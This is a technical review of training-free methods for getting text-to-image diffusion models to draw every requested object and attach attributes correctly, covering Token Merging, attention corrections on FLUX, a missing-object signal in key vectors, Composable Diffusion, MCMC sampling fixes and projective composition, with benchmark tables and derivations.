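*Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the vectors of a phrase together, so that words such as "red" and "cube" share one attention map and cannot be matched to different parts of the image. In "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat", the vectors for "dog", "wearing" and "hat" become one.

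Hu and colleagues found that the image network can still interpret a sum of vectors. When they added the vectors for "hat" to those for "dog" and generated 100 pictures, a detector found a hat in 69% of them, compared with 73% for the ordinary prompt "a dog wearing a hat".

Merging must also account for the end-of-text and padding vectors, which carry a mixed summary of the full prompt. Hu and colleagues replace them with the ones from "a cat and a dog", a prompt that doesn't mention hats or sunglasses. During the first fifth of the steps, they also adjust each merged vector to concentrate its attention in a smaller area and to keep its noise estimate close to the estimate for the phrase it stands for.

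The tests used SDXL with prompts from T2I-CompBench, a standard prompt set for testing combinations. The scores come from a model that answers questions about the images.

| Method on SDXL | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| SynGen | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.507 |
| Token Merging | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.605 |

Shapes came out slightly worse with SynGen than with no correction. The gain was largest for objects that belong to other objects, such as the hat and the sunglasses. On 50 prompts of this kind, GPT-4o rated the pictures 0.49 for plain SDXL, 0.65 with SynGen and 0.95 with Token Merging. SynGen's parser collects adjectives and similar modifiers rather than phrases like "wearing a hat", so the comparison favours Token Merging.

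Hu and colleagues also tested the components in different combinations. Merging, together with the new end-of-text vectors, raised the colour score only from 0.637 to 0.658. Concentrating attention as well raised it to 0.753. But concentrating attention without merging lowered the score to 0.598, apparently because the attention for separate words can become concentrated on the wrong parts of the picture.

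With 50 steps, Token Merging increased the time per picture from 42 seconds to 83. With 20 steps, it took 45 seconds and was almost as accurate, so the correction need not take much longer than ordinary sampling.

### Attention repairs in 2026

These methods correct cross-attention maps in an earlier generation of models, and they can't be applied unchanged to FLUX and related models, which process text and image tokens in one shared sequence.

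Correcting attention can still help these newer models, according to *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026). Its method, ReGA, needs no training and raised GenEval scores on five models of the newer design, including versions of FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. GenEval uses an object detector to check pictures and counts a picture as correct only if it contains everything the prompt asked for (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). Its verdicts agreed with people's 83% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time.

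How much attention repairs help may depend on the text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* (October 2026), a parser-based method, combines corrections to attention with a prefix that rewrites the prompt. The attention corrections contributed more than the prefix on Stable Diffusion, but the prefix contributed more on Sana, a newer model. For colour, the prefix helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it helped Sana, and removing one of the attention corrections from Sana made no significant difference. The paper attributes this to CLIP representing binding poorly, so that better wording helps Stable Diffusion less and the correction has to come later, during sampling. In Sana, the prefix alone may be enough to separate the objects.

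The most elaborate design is *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, July 2026), which is based on the observation that a picture's layout forms before its details. A parser turns the prompt into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. In the first 30% of the steps, CoBind works mainly on getting every object into the picture and in the right position. From 30% to 70% it assigns the attributes, and after that it makes no further corrections.

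For the attributes, CoBind marks out a soft region $M_e$ for each object $e$ and measures what share of an attribute's attention falls inside it:

$$s(a, e) = \frac{\sum_i A_a(i)\, M_e(i)}{\sum_i A_a(i)}$$

The loss then makes the right object compete with the others in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(a, e) = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,e)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(a,e_k)/\tau}}$$

This has the same form as CLIP's training loss, but the wrong answers are the other objects in the same prompt, a contrast CLIP rarely had to learn. CoBind holds the regions fixed while it moves the attributes, so "red" moves towards the cube rather than the cube towards "red". It also weakens each correction as the image comes closer to satisfying it.

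There is no evidence yet that CoBind works. The paper contains tables of scores, but according to its text the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", and the discussion of the tables describes what the results should look like. The failure cases it lists are still useful because they follow from the design. "A red dog and a blue dog" is hard because the method identifies objects by their words, and both are dogs. Overlapping regions cannot capture what it means to hold or support something. If the parser assigns a colour to the wrong noun, CoBind will push the picture towards that mistake.

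### A signal for missing objects

The newer design also allows a different kind of repair. Baek and colleagues had found that a classifier can detect a missing object from FLUX.1-dev's word vectors, and they used this to restore such objects.

They first generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and had two automatic checkers decide which objects were present. They kept only cases where both agreed, which left 822 examples covering 71 kinds of object. For each kind, half the examples came from pictures that contained it and half from pictures that didn't, so a classifier could not succeed by learning that some objects go missing more often than others.

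Attention in FLUX runs in 1,368 parallel units called heads, each with its own key vector for every word. Baek and colleagues trained a classifier on each head's key vectors. The classifiers did little better than chance in the early layers, because the word representations did not yet contain much information from the image, but they did much better in the middle layers. The 91% mentioned earlier is biased upward because it comes from the best head, but the top 300 heads all exceeded 80%.

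The classifiers' estimates change as the image forms. At the start of sampling, they classify every object as missing, which is correct at that point. In the example of the car and the book, the estimated probability that each object was present began to rise when it became recognisable, at the fourth step for the book and the fifth for the car. The probability stayed low for objects that never appeared.

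To use the signal, Baek and colleagues computed the average key vector for missing objects and subtracted the average for present ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\theta$ for each head that stands for "missing". They then shifted the key vectors of the object words in this direction:

$$k \leftarrow k + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the key vectors along $\theta$. For FLUX, $\alpha$ was 5, so the shift is five standard deviations. They applied it in the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps.

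Marking an object more strongly as missing can restore it, plausibly because the network learned during training to draw whatever carries the mark. The mark is strongest at the beginning of every picture, when the network has to start drawing the objects.

They also tried the opposite direction and a random one to check that the direction matters. The scores are for prompts that list two to six objects.

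| Objects in the prompt | FLUX.1-dev | Signal strengthened | Signal reversed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Strengthening the signal helped at every length, and reversing it always hurt. But with six objects, the random direction achieved more than half of the gain, so part of the benefit seems to come from simply disturbing the key vectors. Two other recent corrections, TACA and PLADIS, reached only 0.20 with six objects.

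A second experiment, by Baek and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. They took 100 pictures in which FLUX had left out an object and generated them again. The missing object appeared 70% of the time when they strengthened the signal only for its word, but 14% of the time when they strengthened it only for the objects that were already there. A general disturbance would have helped about equally in both cases.

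The early steps matter here as well. Applying the shift in just the first five steps raised the two-object score from 0.82 to 0.88, and going beyond 15 steps added nothing. When Baek and colleagues skipped the earliest steps and waited until the classifiers were reliable, the score was only 0.83.

Attributes also improved when the shift covered adjectives as well as nouns. On T2I-CompBench, FLUX's shape score rose from 0.50 to 0.58, its texture score from 0.64 to 0.70, and its colour score only from 0.79 to 0.80. Shifting only the nouns lowered the colour score to 0.77. This matches Attend-and-Excite, where strengthening objects did little to keep colours on the right ones.

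The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with smaller gains, from 0.82 to 0.89 for two objects and from 0.24 to 0.35 for six. That model uses vectors from both CLIP and T5, and the classifiers could detect missing objects from the T5 vectors but hardly at all from the CLIP ones. The main side effect was that the models sometimes drew more copies of an object than the prompt specified.

### Objects that crowd one another out

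FLUX's scores for two to six objects can also show whether each object becomes less likely to appear when the prompt names others. Longer lists are bound to fail more often regardless, because there are more objects to miss.

The answer depends on what the scores count. Baek and colleagues took their two-object prompts from GenEval, which counts an image as correct only if both objects appear. They wrote the longer prompts in the same format and don't state the scoring rule for these, but the scores only make sense if every requested object must appear. If FLUX's score of 0.18 on six-object prompts were the share of objects present, it would draw about one object on average when asked for six, although it draws at least 1.6 when asked for two.

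If objects appear independently, the implied rate per object is the $n$th root of the score for $n$ objects. For three objects, it is the cube root of 0.63, or 0.86. The third column below shows the independence baseline, calculated from the two-object rate of 0.90.

| Objects | Score | Baseline at 0.90 per object | Implied rate per object | Implied rate, signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
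| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The implied rate falls with every object added, whereas it would stay at 0.90 if objects did not affect one another. FLUX gets six objects right only a third as often as a constant 0.90 would predict. Even this baseline is lenient, because the 0.90 already includes any interference between two objects, and single objects are trivial for modern models, according to Ghosh and colleagues. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same calculation shows the rate falling from 0.91 to 0.79.

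The implied rates assume that the objects within a picture fail independently, but the fall from two objects to six doesn't depend on that assumption. With six objects, 82% of pictures lacked at least one, so the average picture lacked at least 0.82 objects, and at most 86% of the objects appeared. With two objects, about 90% appeared, provided that the faulty pictures usually lacked only one.

Harder objects probably don't explain the fall, because Baek and colleagues drew the objects for the longer prompts at random from GenEval's list. Measurement may explain some of it, since each object has less room when there are six, and a detector can miss small or overlapping ones. But an intervention that only changes key vectors more than doubled the six-object score, so much of the shortfall must be in the pictures themselves.

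By the standard set out earlier, FLUX's conditions degrade when combined, but far less than those in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Hand-checked results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 imply per-object rates of 0.70 with two objects and 0.52 with three.

### What a repair without retraining proves

None of these methods changes the image network's weights. If a correction makes FLUX draw a missing car, FLUX could already draw that car in that scene, and it left the car out because of how it used the prompt. More training data on cars is therefore not the only remedy, or the obvious one.

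The argument is strong for omissions. Attend-and-Excite and the shifted key vectors require only that the words naming objects be identified, and the prompt already contains those words. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a comparable disturbance to the wrong words restored few objects in the 100 failed pictures.

The argument is weaker for misassignment. SynGen uses a parser to link "red" to "cube", then corrects the attention to enforce that link. Its success shows that the image network can put red on the cube when its attention is held in place, but not that the network had extracted the link from the text vectors. Other evidence suggests that those vectors usually contain the link, but SynGen's success can't confirm this because the parser supplied the link.

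Correcting attention also works only on some prompts. Attend-and-Excite can produce an elephant in a sombrero, but the image looks something like a painting and lacks the realism that users normally expect. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to combinations that lie outside what Stable Diffusion learned about real photographs, and adjusting attention cannot add knowledge that is missing from the weights. Failed repairs are harder to interpret. FLUX still missed something in 60% of its six-object pictures after the signal was strengthened, either because the network cannot reliably fit six objects into one scene or because the intervention is too crude to make it do so.

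All of these repairs need access to the model's internals, which companies don't normally give when they offer a model only through a website or programming interface. The older repairs also run the network extra times and compute gradients through it, which roughly doubled the time per picture. Shifting the key vectors avoids the gradients, but someone first has to collect labelled pictures for each new model.

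## Composable Diffusion and separate noise estimates

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced Composable Diffusion in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. The method runs the network on each phrase separately and adds up the noise estimates, whereas the attention repairs still give the network the whole prompt at once.

### Adding energies

The idea comes from energy-based models. An energy-based model is a network that gives each picture $x$ a number $E(x)$, called its energy, which is low for probable pictures:

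$$p(x) \propto e^{-E(x)}$$

Multiplying two such probabilities is the same as adding their energies. A picture is probable under the product only if neither model gives it a high energy.

*Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and Mordatch, 2020) combined separately trained models by adding their energies. On simple rendered scenes, a position model alone put the main object in the right place 98.4% of the time, and a colour model alone got its colour right 99.7% of the time. When the two were combined, the position was right 80.1% of the time and the colour 81.3%, so both were right in at most 80.1% of pictures. If each model had kept its accuracy and their errors were independent, both would have been right in about 98%.

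Liu and colleagues moved the idea to diffusion models because energy-based models are unstable in training and hard to scale up. A diffusion model's noise estimate points in the direction in which the energy would rise fastest. Basic samplers need only this estimate, not the energy itself, which the model does not compute.

### The formulas for AND and NOT

Liu and colleagues want pictures that satisfy the conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ together. They start from

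$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid x)$$

Combining separate noise estimates in Composable Diffusion assumes that the conditions are independent given the image. For a given image, knowing that it matches "a red cube" must provide no further information about whether it matches "a blue ball". *CoInD* (2025) found that trained diffusion models violate this assumption, and that the violation grows as the attribute combinations in the training data move further from independence.

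By Bayes' rule, $p(c_i \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c_i)/p(x)$. Substituting this gives

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant. Each remaining term is a score, which the network supplies as a noise estimate. The combined estimate is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[\epsilon(x \mid c_i) - \epsilon(x)\right]$$

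The derivation gives $w_i = 1$ for every condition, but Liu and colleagues made the weights adjustable so that users can strengthen a condition. With a single condition, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance. With $n$ conditions, the network runs $n + 1$ times per step, compared with twice for classifier-free guidance.

Suppose that at one pixel the noise estimate is 0.20 with the empty prompt, 0.30 with "a red cube" and 0.15 with "a blue ball". With both weights at 1, the combined estimate is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. With both at 7, it is 0.20 + 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.55. The cube has more influence at this pixel because its prompt changes the estimate more. If the two prompts changed it by equal and opposite amounts, the result would be 0.20, the same as with the empty prompt.

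To leave something out, the method divides by its probability. For a picture that matches $c$ but not $\tilde{c}$, the formulas are

$$p(x \mid c, \text{not } \tilde{c}) \propto p(x)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid \tilde{c})}, \qquad \hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x) + w\left[\epsilon(x \mid c) - \epsilon(x \mid \tilde{c})\right]$$

With the numbers above, a red cube without a blue ball gives 0.20 + (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.35.

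Negation is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues point out that "not dark" could describe a bright image or random noise. Du, Li and Mordatch found that negating a concept by itself produces chaotic textures, so both papers pair the negated concept with something the picture should contain.

Part of the problem is that dividing by a probability only roughly approximates "not". The probability that a picture has no ball is one minus the probability that it has one. If the chance of a ball falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of no ball hardly changes, but dividing by the chance of a ball gives a factor a hundred times larger. The sampler can therefore keep moving away from balls long after the picture has lost any trace of one. Du, Li and Mordatch weakened the effect by raising the negated probability to the power 0.01.

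### One, two and three conditions

Liu and colleagues ran tests on object positions, object relations and faces. For each, they trained a model on pictures labelled with one condition at a time, and combined conditions only when sampling. The position pictures came from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with simple shapes, and each label gave the coordinates of one object. The relation labels were descriptions such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". The face labels covered smiling, glasses and gender, and requests for faces could include negations.

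A classifier checked 5,000 generated pictures in each setting, and a picture counted as correct only if it met every condition. The baseline below is the product of the success rates for single conditions.

| Conditions | Composable Diffusion | Independence baseline | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 position | 86.4% | – | 70.5% |
| 2 positions | 59.2% | 74.7% | 28.2% |
| 3 positions | 31.4% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
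| 1 relation | 60.4% | – | 78.1% |
| 2 relations | 21.8% | 36.5% | 24.2% |
| 3 relations | 2.8% | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| 1 face attribute | 99.3% | – | 98.7% |
| 2 face attributes | 92.7% | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| 3 face attributes | 68.9% | 97.8% | 80.9% |

For three positions, Composable Diffusion beat the next best method, an energy-based model, by 24.02 percentage points. It still succeeded only about half as often as it would have if it met each condition independently. The shortfall was much worse for relations, where the energy-based model did slightly better, although its images scored as less realistic on an automatic measure. LACE, which uses classifiers to steer an older kind of image generator, did best on two or three face attributes.

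The method worked best on faces, perhaps because a smile and a pair of glasses each have a fixed place on a face, so the separate runs rarely change the same part of the picture.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image diffusion model, on each task. On faces it scored 98.7% with one attribute, 48.7% with two and 27.2% with three, which is about what a model would score if it followed one attribute and left the others to chance. On positions it scored below 1% even with a single object, so we can learn little about combining conditions from that comparison.

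For ordinary text prompts, the evidence consists of example pictures. In one example, GLIDE received a long sentence about a pink sky, a sailboat and overwater bungalows. It drew the bungalows less accurately than when the sampler composed three short prompts. The method could also place more than five objects in a CLEVR scene, although no training picture had more than five.

Each of these results combines noise estimates from a single network. Liu and colleagues had limited success combining diffusion models trained on different datasets, although Du, Li and Mordatch had done this with energy-based models. Liu and colleagues suggest making the noise estimate the gradient of an actual energy function, since ordinary diffusion training doesn't guarantee that such a function exists.

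### Two prompts, one object

Splitting the prompt keeps the phrases apart but doesn't assign each object a place in the image. Given a faint shape in the middle of the noisy image, the noise estimate for "a cat" pushes it towards a cat, the estimate for "a dog" pushes it towards a dog, and their sum pushes it towards something in between. A joint prompt at least lets the network use what it learned from photographs of cats next to dogs.

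The formula doesn't penalise such a hybrid. It favours pictures that match both "a cat" and "a dog", and a single animal with features of each may match both quite well. When Liu and colleagues composed "a dog" with "the sky", they got a dog-shaped cloud, while GLIDE's picture for "a dog and the sky" was a dog under the sky. The cloud satisfies both conditions, but not in the way most users would mean.

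Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Missing concepts.** GLIDE could not draw "a person" because OpenAI had trained it to avoid generating people.
- **Misassignment.** A request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear.
- **Merging.** One picture showed a bird-shaped object with the colours of a flower, and another a sofa-shaped object with a dog's fur.

Merging usually happened when the objects were in the centre of the picture, as one would expect if both runs act on the same patches. The red bear may have a similar cause, since nothing in the phrase about the forest stops the network from changing the patches where the bear is forming.

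The energy-based version had the same weakness. Du, Li and Mordatch trained a model to place one green cube in a scene, then combined it with itself to get two. The combined model drew two cubes when the requested positions were far apart, but only one when they were too close. The researchers regard this as the model keeping to the constraints of its training data.

The tests of Attend-and-Excite included Composable Diffusion running on Stable Diffusion, and Chefer and colleagues saw frequent merging. For "a cat and a dog", the pictures tended to put a dog's face on a cat's body or the reverse, and "a frog and a pink bench" could give a frog in the shape of a bench. When people chose the best of four methods, Composable Diffusion mostly did worse than leaving Stable Diffusion alone:

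| Prompts | Votes for Stable Diffusion | Votes for Composable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 2.3% | 0% |
| An animal and a coloured object | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Two coloured objects | 5.7% | 9.8% |

It did better only on prompts with two colours, where the text encoder has the most to mix up. This fits the explanation, but the difference is small and people judged only ten prompts of each kind.

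Automatic scores can hide cases where two objects merge into one. When Chefer and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with its most neglected object, Composable Diffusion came second to Attend-and-Excite on some sets of prompts. They explain that a car shaped like a bird can score well for both "a bird" and "a car". When they then had another model caption the pictures and compared the captions with the prompts, Composable Diffusion came last on all three sets.

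### The noised product is a different distribution

Composable Diffusion also has a sampling fault. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) attribute failures of composition to the sampler rather than the model.

Take the plain product of two distributions, $q^1$ and $q^2$. To sample from it, an ordinary diffusion sampler needs the score of the noised product at every noise level. That means multiplying the distributions first and then adding noise:

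$$\nabla \log \int q^1(x_0)\, q^2(x_0)\, q(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0$$

Here $x_0$ is a clean picture, and $q(x_t \mid x_0)$ is the probability that adding noise turns it into $x_t$. But each network has learned the score of its own noised distribution, so adding the scores reverses the order. It adds noise first and then multiplies:

$$\nabla \log \int q^1(x_0)\, q(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0 + \nabla \log \int q^2(x_0)\, q(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0$$

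The two expressions agree when no noise is left, but generally not before.

Suppose a picture is a single number, and let $q^1$ and $q^2$ both be normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Their product, rescaled to add up to one, has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5. If the noise is added first, each distribution widens to variance 2, and their rescaled product has variance 1. The score of a normal distribution with mean 0 is $-x$ divided by the variance. At $x = 1.5$ the correct score is −1, but the sum of the two noised distributions' scores is −1.5, so the sampler pulls the number towards the mean 50% too strongly.

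The assumption behind Composable Diffusion has the same problem. Two conditions can be independent given a finished picture but dependent given a noisy one, because the noise makes it uncertain what the picture shows.

Du and colleagues keep the summed score but change how the sampler uses it. The product of the noised distributions becomes the right product as the noise goes to zero, so it can serve as a series of stepping stones. At each noise level the sampler makes several small random moves before going on to the next:

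$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, s(x) + \eta\, \xi$$

where $s(x)$ is the summed score, $\eta$ the step size and $\xi$ fresh random noise. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, meaning that after enough moves the results settle into a chosen distribution, here the product at that noise level. In its simplest form, it amounts to repeating the ordinary denoising step without lowering the noise level.

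More accurate versions reject some of the moves that lead to less probable pictures. This requires comparing the probabilities of two pictures, which isn't possible with a noise estimate, so Du and colleagues also trained diffusion models that compute an energy and take its gradient as the noise estimate.

They first tried the correction on points in a plane, combining a ring of eight clusters with a narrow strip. The average log-likelihood of the samples under the correct product, where higher is better, rose from −6.47 with the ordinary sampler to 2.40 with MCMC. Giving the ordinary sampler enough extra steps to match MCMC's computation raised it only to −2.92, so the extra computation explains only part of the gain.

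They then combined the positions of one to five cubes in CLEVR scenes. The ordinary sampler here is the method of Liu and colleagues.

| Cubes | Ordinary sampler | MCMC | MCMC with rejection, energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 73.6% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 64.1% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

These gains seem to come from better sampling in general, and the table gives little sign that MCMC especially helps with combinations. MCMC added 8.3 points with one cube, where there is nothing to compose, and only 4.9 with five. For the energy model, MCMC with rejection added about 21 points in both cases.

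The scores also fall surprisingly slowly. If each cube independently had a 70.8% chance of being in the right place, all five would be right in 18% of pictures. Du and colleagues describe the score as the share of pictures with every cube in place, but in their appendix they describe marking cubes individually. If the score is per cube, that would explain the slow decline, but these figures could not be compared with the earlier ones from Liu and colleagues.

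The largest improvement came when a general model of photographs was combined with a separate classifier, where MCMC raised the share of pictures showing the requested kind of object from 18.6% to 89.9%. For text prompts, Du and colleagues again offer only example pictures, some with several objects in the right colours. Sampling can take five times as long, and the energy models double the memory and computation. The method also fails when the distributions don't overlap, because no picture satisfies both.

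Later corrections assign weights to a batch of pictures as they form, then copy the ones with high weights and drop the others. In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025), a picture gains weight when the two scores point the same way and loses weight when they point opposite ways. On eight prompts with two coloured objects, SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.16 to 0.28. That test corrected ordinary guidance on a whole prompt, at a different guidance scale, so it is not evidence about composing prompts.

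Skreta and colleagues tested composition on molecules that should bind to two proteins. For the plain product of two models, the correction barely changed the average combined binding score, from 69.0 to 69.8. When they squared the product to strengthen both conditions, the correction raised the score from 68.1 to 75.5.

Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026) study this fault in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*. They note that many weighting schemes are exact in theory, and they derive a setting that limits how fast the weights can grow at any moment, though other settings sometimes gave better samples in their experiments.

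Better sampling alone cannot prevent hybrids of a cat and a dog. Even an exact sampler draws from the distribution the formula defines, so it will often produce hybrids if that distribution gives them high probability.

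## When adding scores gives the intended combination

Adding scores in Composable Diffusion amounts to multiplying the conditional distributions and dividing by the unconditional one. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) found that this can define the wrong distribution even if every network predicts its scores perfectly. Dividing by a different distribution sometimes gives the right one.

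### Conditioning on something that never happens

Suppose every training picture contains exactly one object. Let $c_1$ mean that there is an object in the lower left and $c_2$ that there is one in the upper right. To get both, Composable Diffusion uses

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\, p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

The distribution $p(x \mid c_1)$ gives non-zero probability only to pictures with a single object in the lower left. A product is zero wherever one of its factors is zero, so the product in Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every picture with two objects. The left-hand side, the distribution of training pictures given both conditions, is undefined because no training picture has objects in both places. People can imagine a wider distribution in which both objects occur, but the network was not trained on one.

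The plain product $p(x \mid c_1)\, p(x \mid c_2)$ has the same limit, since it cannot go outside the support of either factor.

In practice the sampler still produces a picture, because added noise gives every picture at least a tiny probability, but we can't use Bayes' rule to predict what the picture will be.

### Two pixels

Take a picture with only two pixels, each with a value near 5 if it contains an object and near 0 if it doesn't. Let the background $p_b$, the first object $p_1$ and the second object $p_2$ be normal distributions with variance 1 in each pixel and centres at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). Multiplying the two objects and dividing by the background gives

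$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_b} \propto e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left[(x-5)^2 + y^2 + x^2 + (y-5)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right]} = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left[(x-5)^2 + (y-5)^2\right]}$$

This has its centre at (5, 5), so both objects are present and at full brightness.

The division is essential. At (5, 5), each one-object distribution has only $e^{-12.5}$ of its peak density, or about four millionths, and the product of these two fractions is $e^{-25}$. The background's density there is also $e^{-25}$ of its peak, so dividing by it cancels this factor.

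Other formulas go wrong. The last two columns below give the density relative to each formula's own peak.

| Formula | Most probable picture | No objects (0, 0) | Both objects (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product divided by the background | (5, 5) | 0.00000000001 | 1 |
| Plain product | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| Product divided by an equal mixture of the two | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

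The plain product gives a blend with two half-bright pixels. Composable Diffusion would use the equal mixture of $p_1$ and $p_2$ here, because that is the unconditional distribution of one-object pictures. Wherever the two pixels are equally bright, $p_1$, $p_2$ and the mixture all have the same density, so the formula reduces to $p_1$. Among these pictures, $p_1$ is highest when both pixels are half-bright and equally low when both are dark or both are fully bright, so the formula rates "no objects" as highly as "both objects".

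More objects make this worse. Bradley and colleagues worked out the case of $n$ pixels and $n$ objects, where each pixel in the most probable picture has $1/n$ of the right brightness. With nine objects, that is about 0.6 instead of 5, which is within the ordinary variation of an empty picture. With only three objects, an empty picture has about 270,000 times the probability density of a picture with all three.

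### What counts as the right combination

The correct combination is obvious in the two-pixel case, but it needs a definition when the request is for an oil painting of a particular dog. Bradley and colleagues propose projective composition, in which the result must match each component in the aspect that component was meant to control. For each component $p_i$, the user chooses a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts this aspect from a picture, such as its style or the pixels around one location. A distribution $\hat{p}$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, $\Pi_i(x)$ has the same distribution whether $x$ comes from $\hat{p}$ or from $p_i$.

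In the painting example, the results should have the same distribution of styles as the oil paintings and the same distribution of subjects as the photographs. The photographs' style doesn't matter, so the results can lie outside the support of every component. The definition gives no method for producing such a distribution, and there may be several such distributions or none.

Bradley and colleagues then give a requirement, called factorized conditionals, under which adding scores provably works. The pixels must divide into regions that don't overlap, with one region $M_i$ for each condition and a remainder $M_b$, such that

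$$p_i(x) = p_i(x_{M_i})\; p_b(x_{\text{outside } M_i}), \qquad p_b(x) = p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_b(x_{M_i})$$

According to the first equation, anyone could make a picture from $p_i$ by taking a background picture and repainting region $M_i$, without regard to the rest. The second equation requires the regions of the background to be independent of one another. When we divide $p_i$ by $p_b$, everything outside $M_i$ cancels, and the whole formula becomes

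$$p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} = p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_i(x_{M_i})$$

Each region then looks just as it does in its own component. The sampler doesn't need the regions' locations as input, because the cancellation happens in the scores. In the two-pixel example, the score of $p_1$ minus the background score is (5, 0), which affects only the first pixel, and the difference for $p_2$ is (0, 5), which affects only the second.

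The requirement also removes the sampling fault that Du and colleagues found in noised products. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so regions that start out independent stay independent. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ widens all three distributions in the example to variance $1 + \sigma^2$. Combining them then gives a centre of (5, 5) and a variance of $1 + \sigma^2$. Adding noise to the correct answer gives the same result, so an ordinary sampler is enough.

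Researchers often check whether the score differences are at right angles to each other, as (5, 0) and (0, 5) are. Factorized conditionals guarantee right angles, but right angles don't guarantee factorized conditionals, because the regions of the background may still depend on one another. *Learning to Be Different* (2026), which applies the theory to robot control, adds that composition doesn't generally require right angles to succeed.

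### Up to nine objects

Bradley and colleagues tested the theory on CLEVR scenes by composing up to nine locations. They used the raw scores without guidance.

| Run | Pictures for each location | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One object there | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then degrades |
| B | One object there | One object anywhere | Fails, often with no objects at all |
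| C | One object there and 0–4 elsewhere | 1–5 objects anywhere | Gets past five objects, with flaws at high numbers |

The evidence is sample pictures rather than success rates, but the contrast between A and B is clear. Both runs compose the same one-object distributions, so the difference comes entirely from the divisor. Run B produces empty scenes, as the Gaussian example predicts. Run A probably degrades because objects cast shadows on one another and overlap, so their regions are not quite independent.

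Run C divides by the unconditional distribution, as run B does, and still works fairly well. Its pictures are cluttered, so a picture with an object at one chosen location looks much like any other picture outside that location. Bradley and colleagues made this precise for a simple case where each of $n$ locations contains an object with probability $q$, independently of the others. The mean squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the ideal background is

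$$\frac{1-q}{nq}$$

With $q = 0.3$, the typical difference is about 51% for nine locations and 15% for 100, so nine locations are far from the ideal and the approximation improves slowly as locations are added. The trained network may have been closer to the ideal than its training data was, since it sometimes drew six objects although no training picture had more than five.

Clutter may also explain why Composable Diffusion often works on ordinary prompts, because photographs contain many things besides the one in the prompt. Many of Liu and colleagues' successful examples also place their objects in different parts of the picture. One composed "a horse" with "a yellow flower field", and horses tend to be in the foreground. Using SDXL, Bradley and colleagues successfully composed "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat". When they composed "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse", both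 prompts controlled the main subject and the image was muddled.

### Yellow with blue, but not with red

The regions don't have to be spatial. In another CLEVR experiment, Bradley and colleagues composed objects of different colours. Yellow combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with brown, gray, green or red.

The explanation is that computers store colours as separate red, green and blue values. Yellow objects differ from the gray background in these scenes mainly in their low blue values, so yellow's "region" is roughly the blue channel of the whole picture. Blue, cyan and magenta objects have blue values close to the background's and differ from it in the other channels, so they don't interfere with yellow. The four colours that failed also change the blue channel. Red combined only with cyan.

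The visible difference between two colours doesn't seem to explain these results alone. People can easily tell red from yellow, and a scene with one object of each colour is ordinary.

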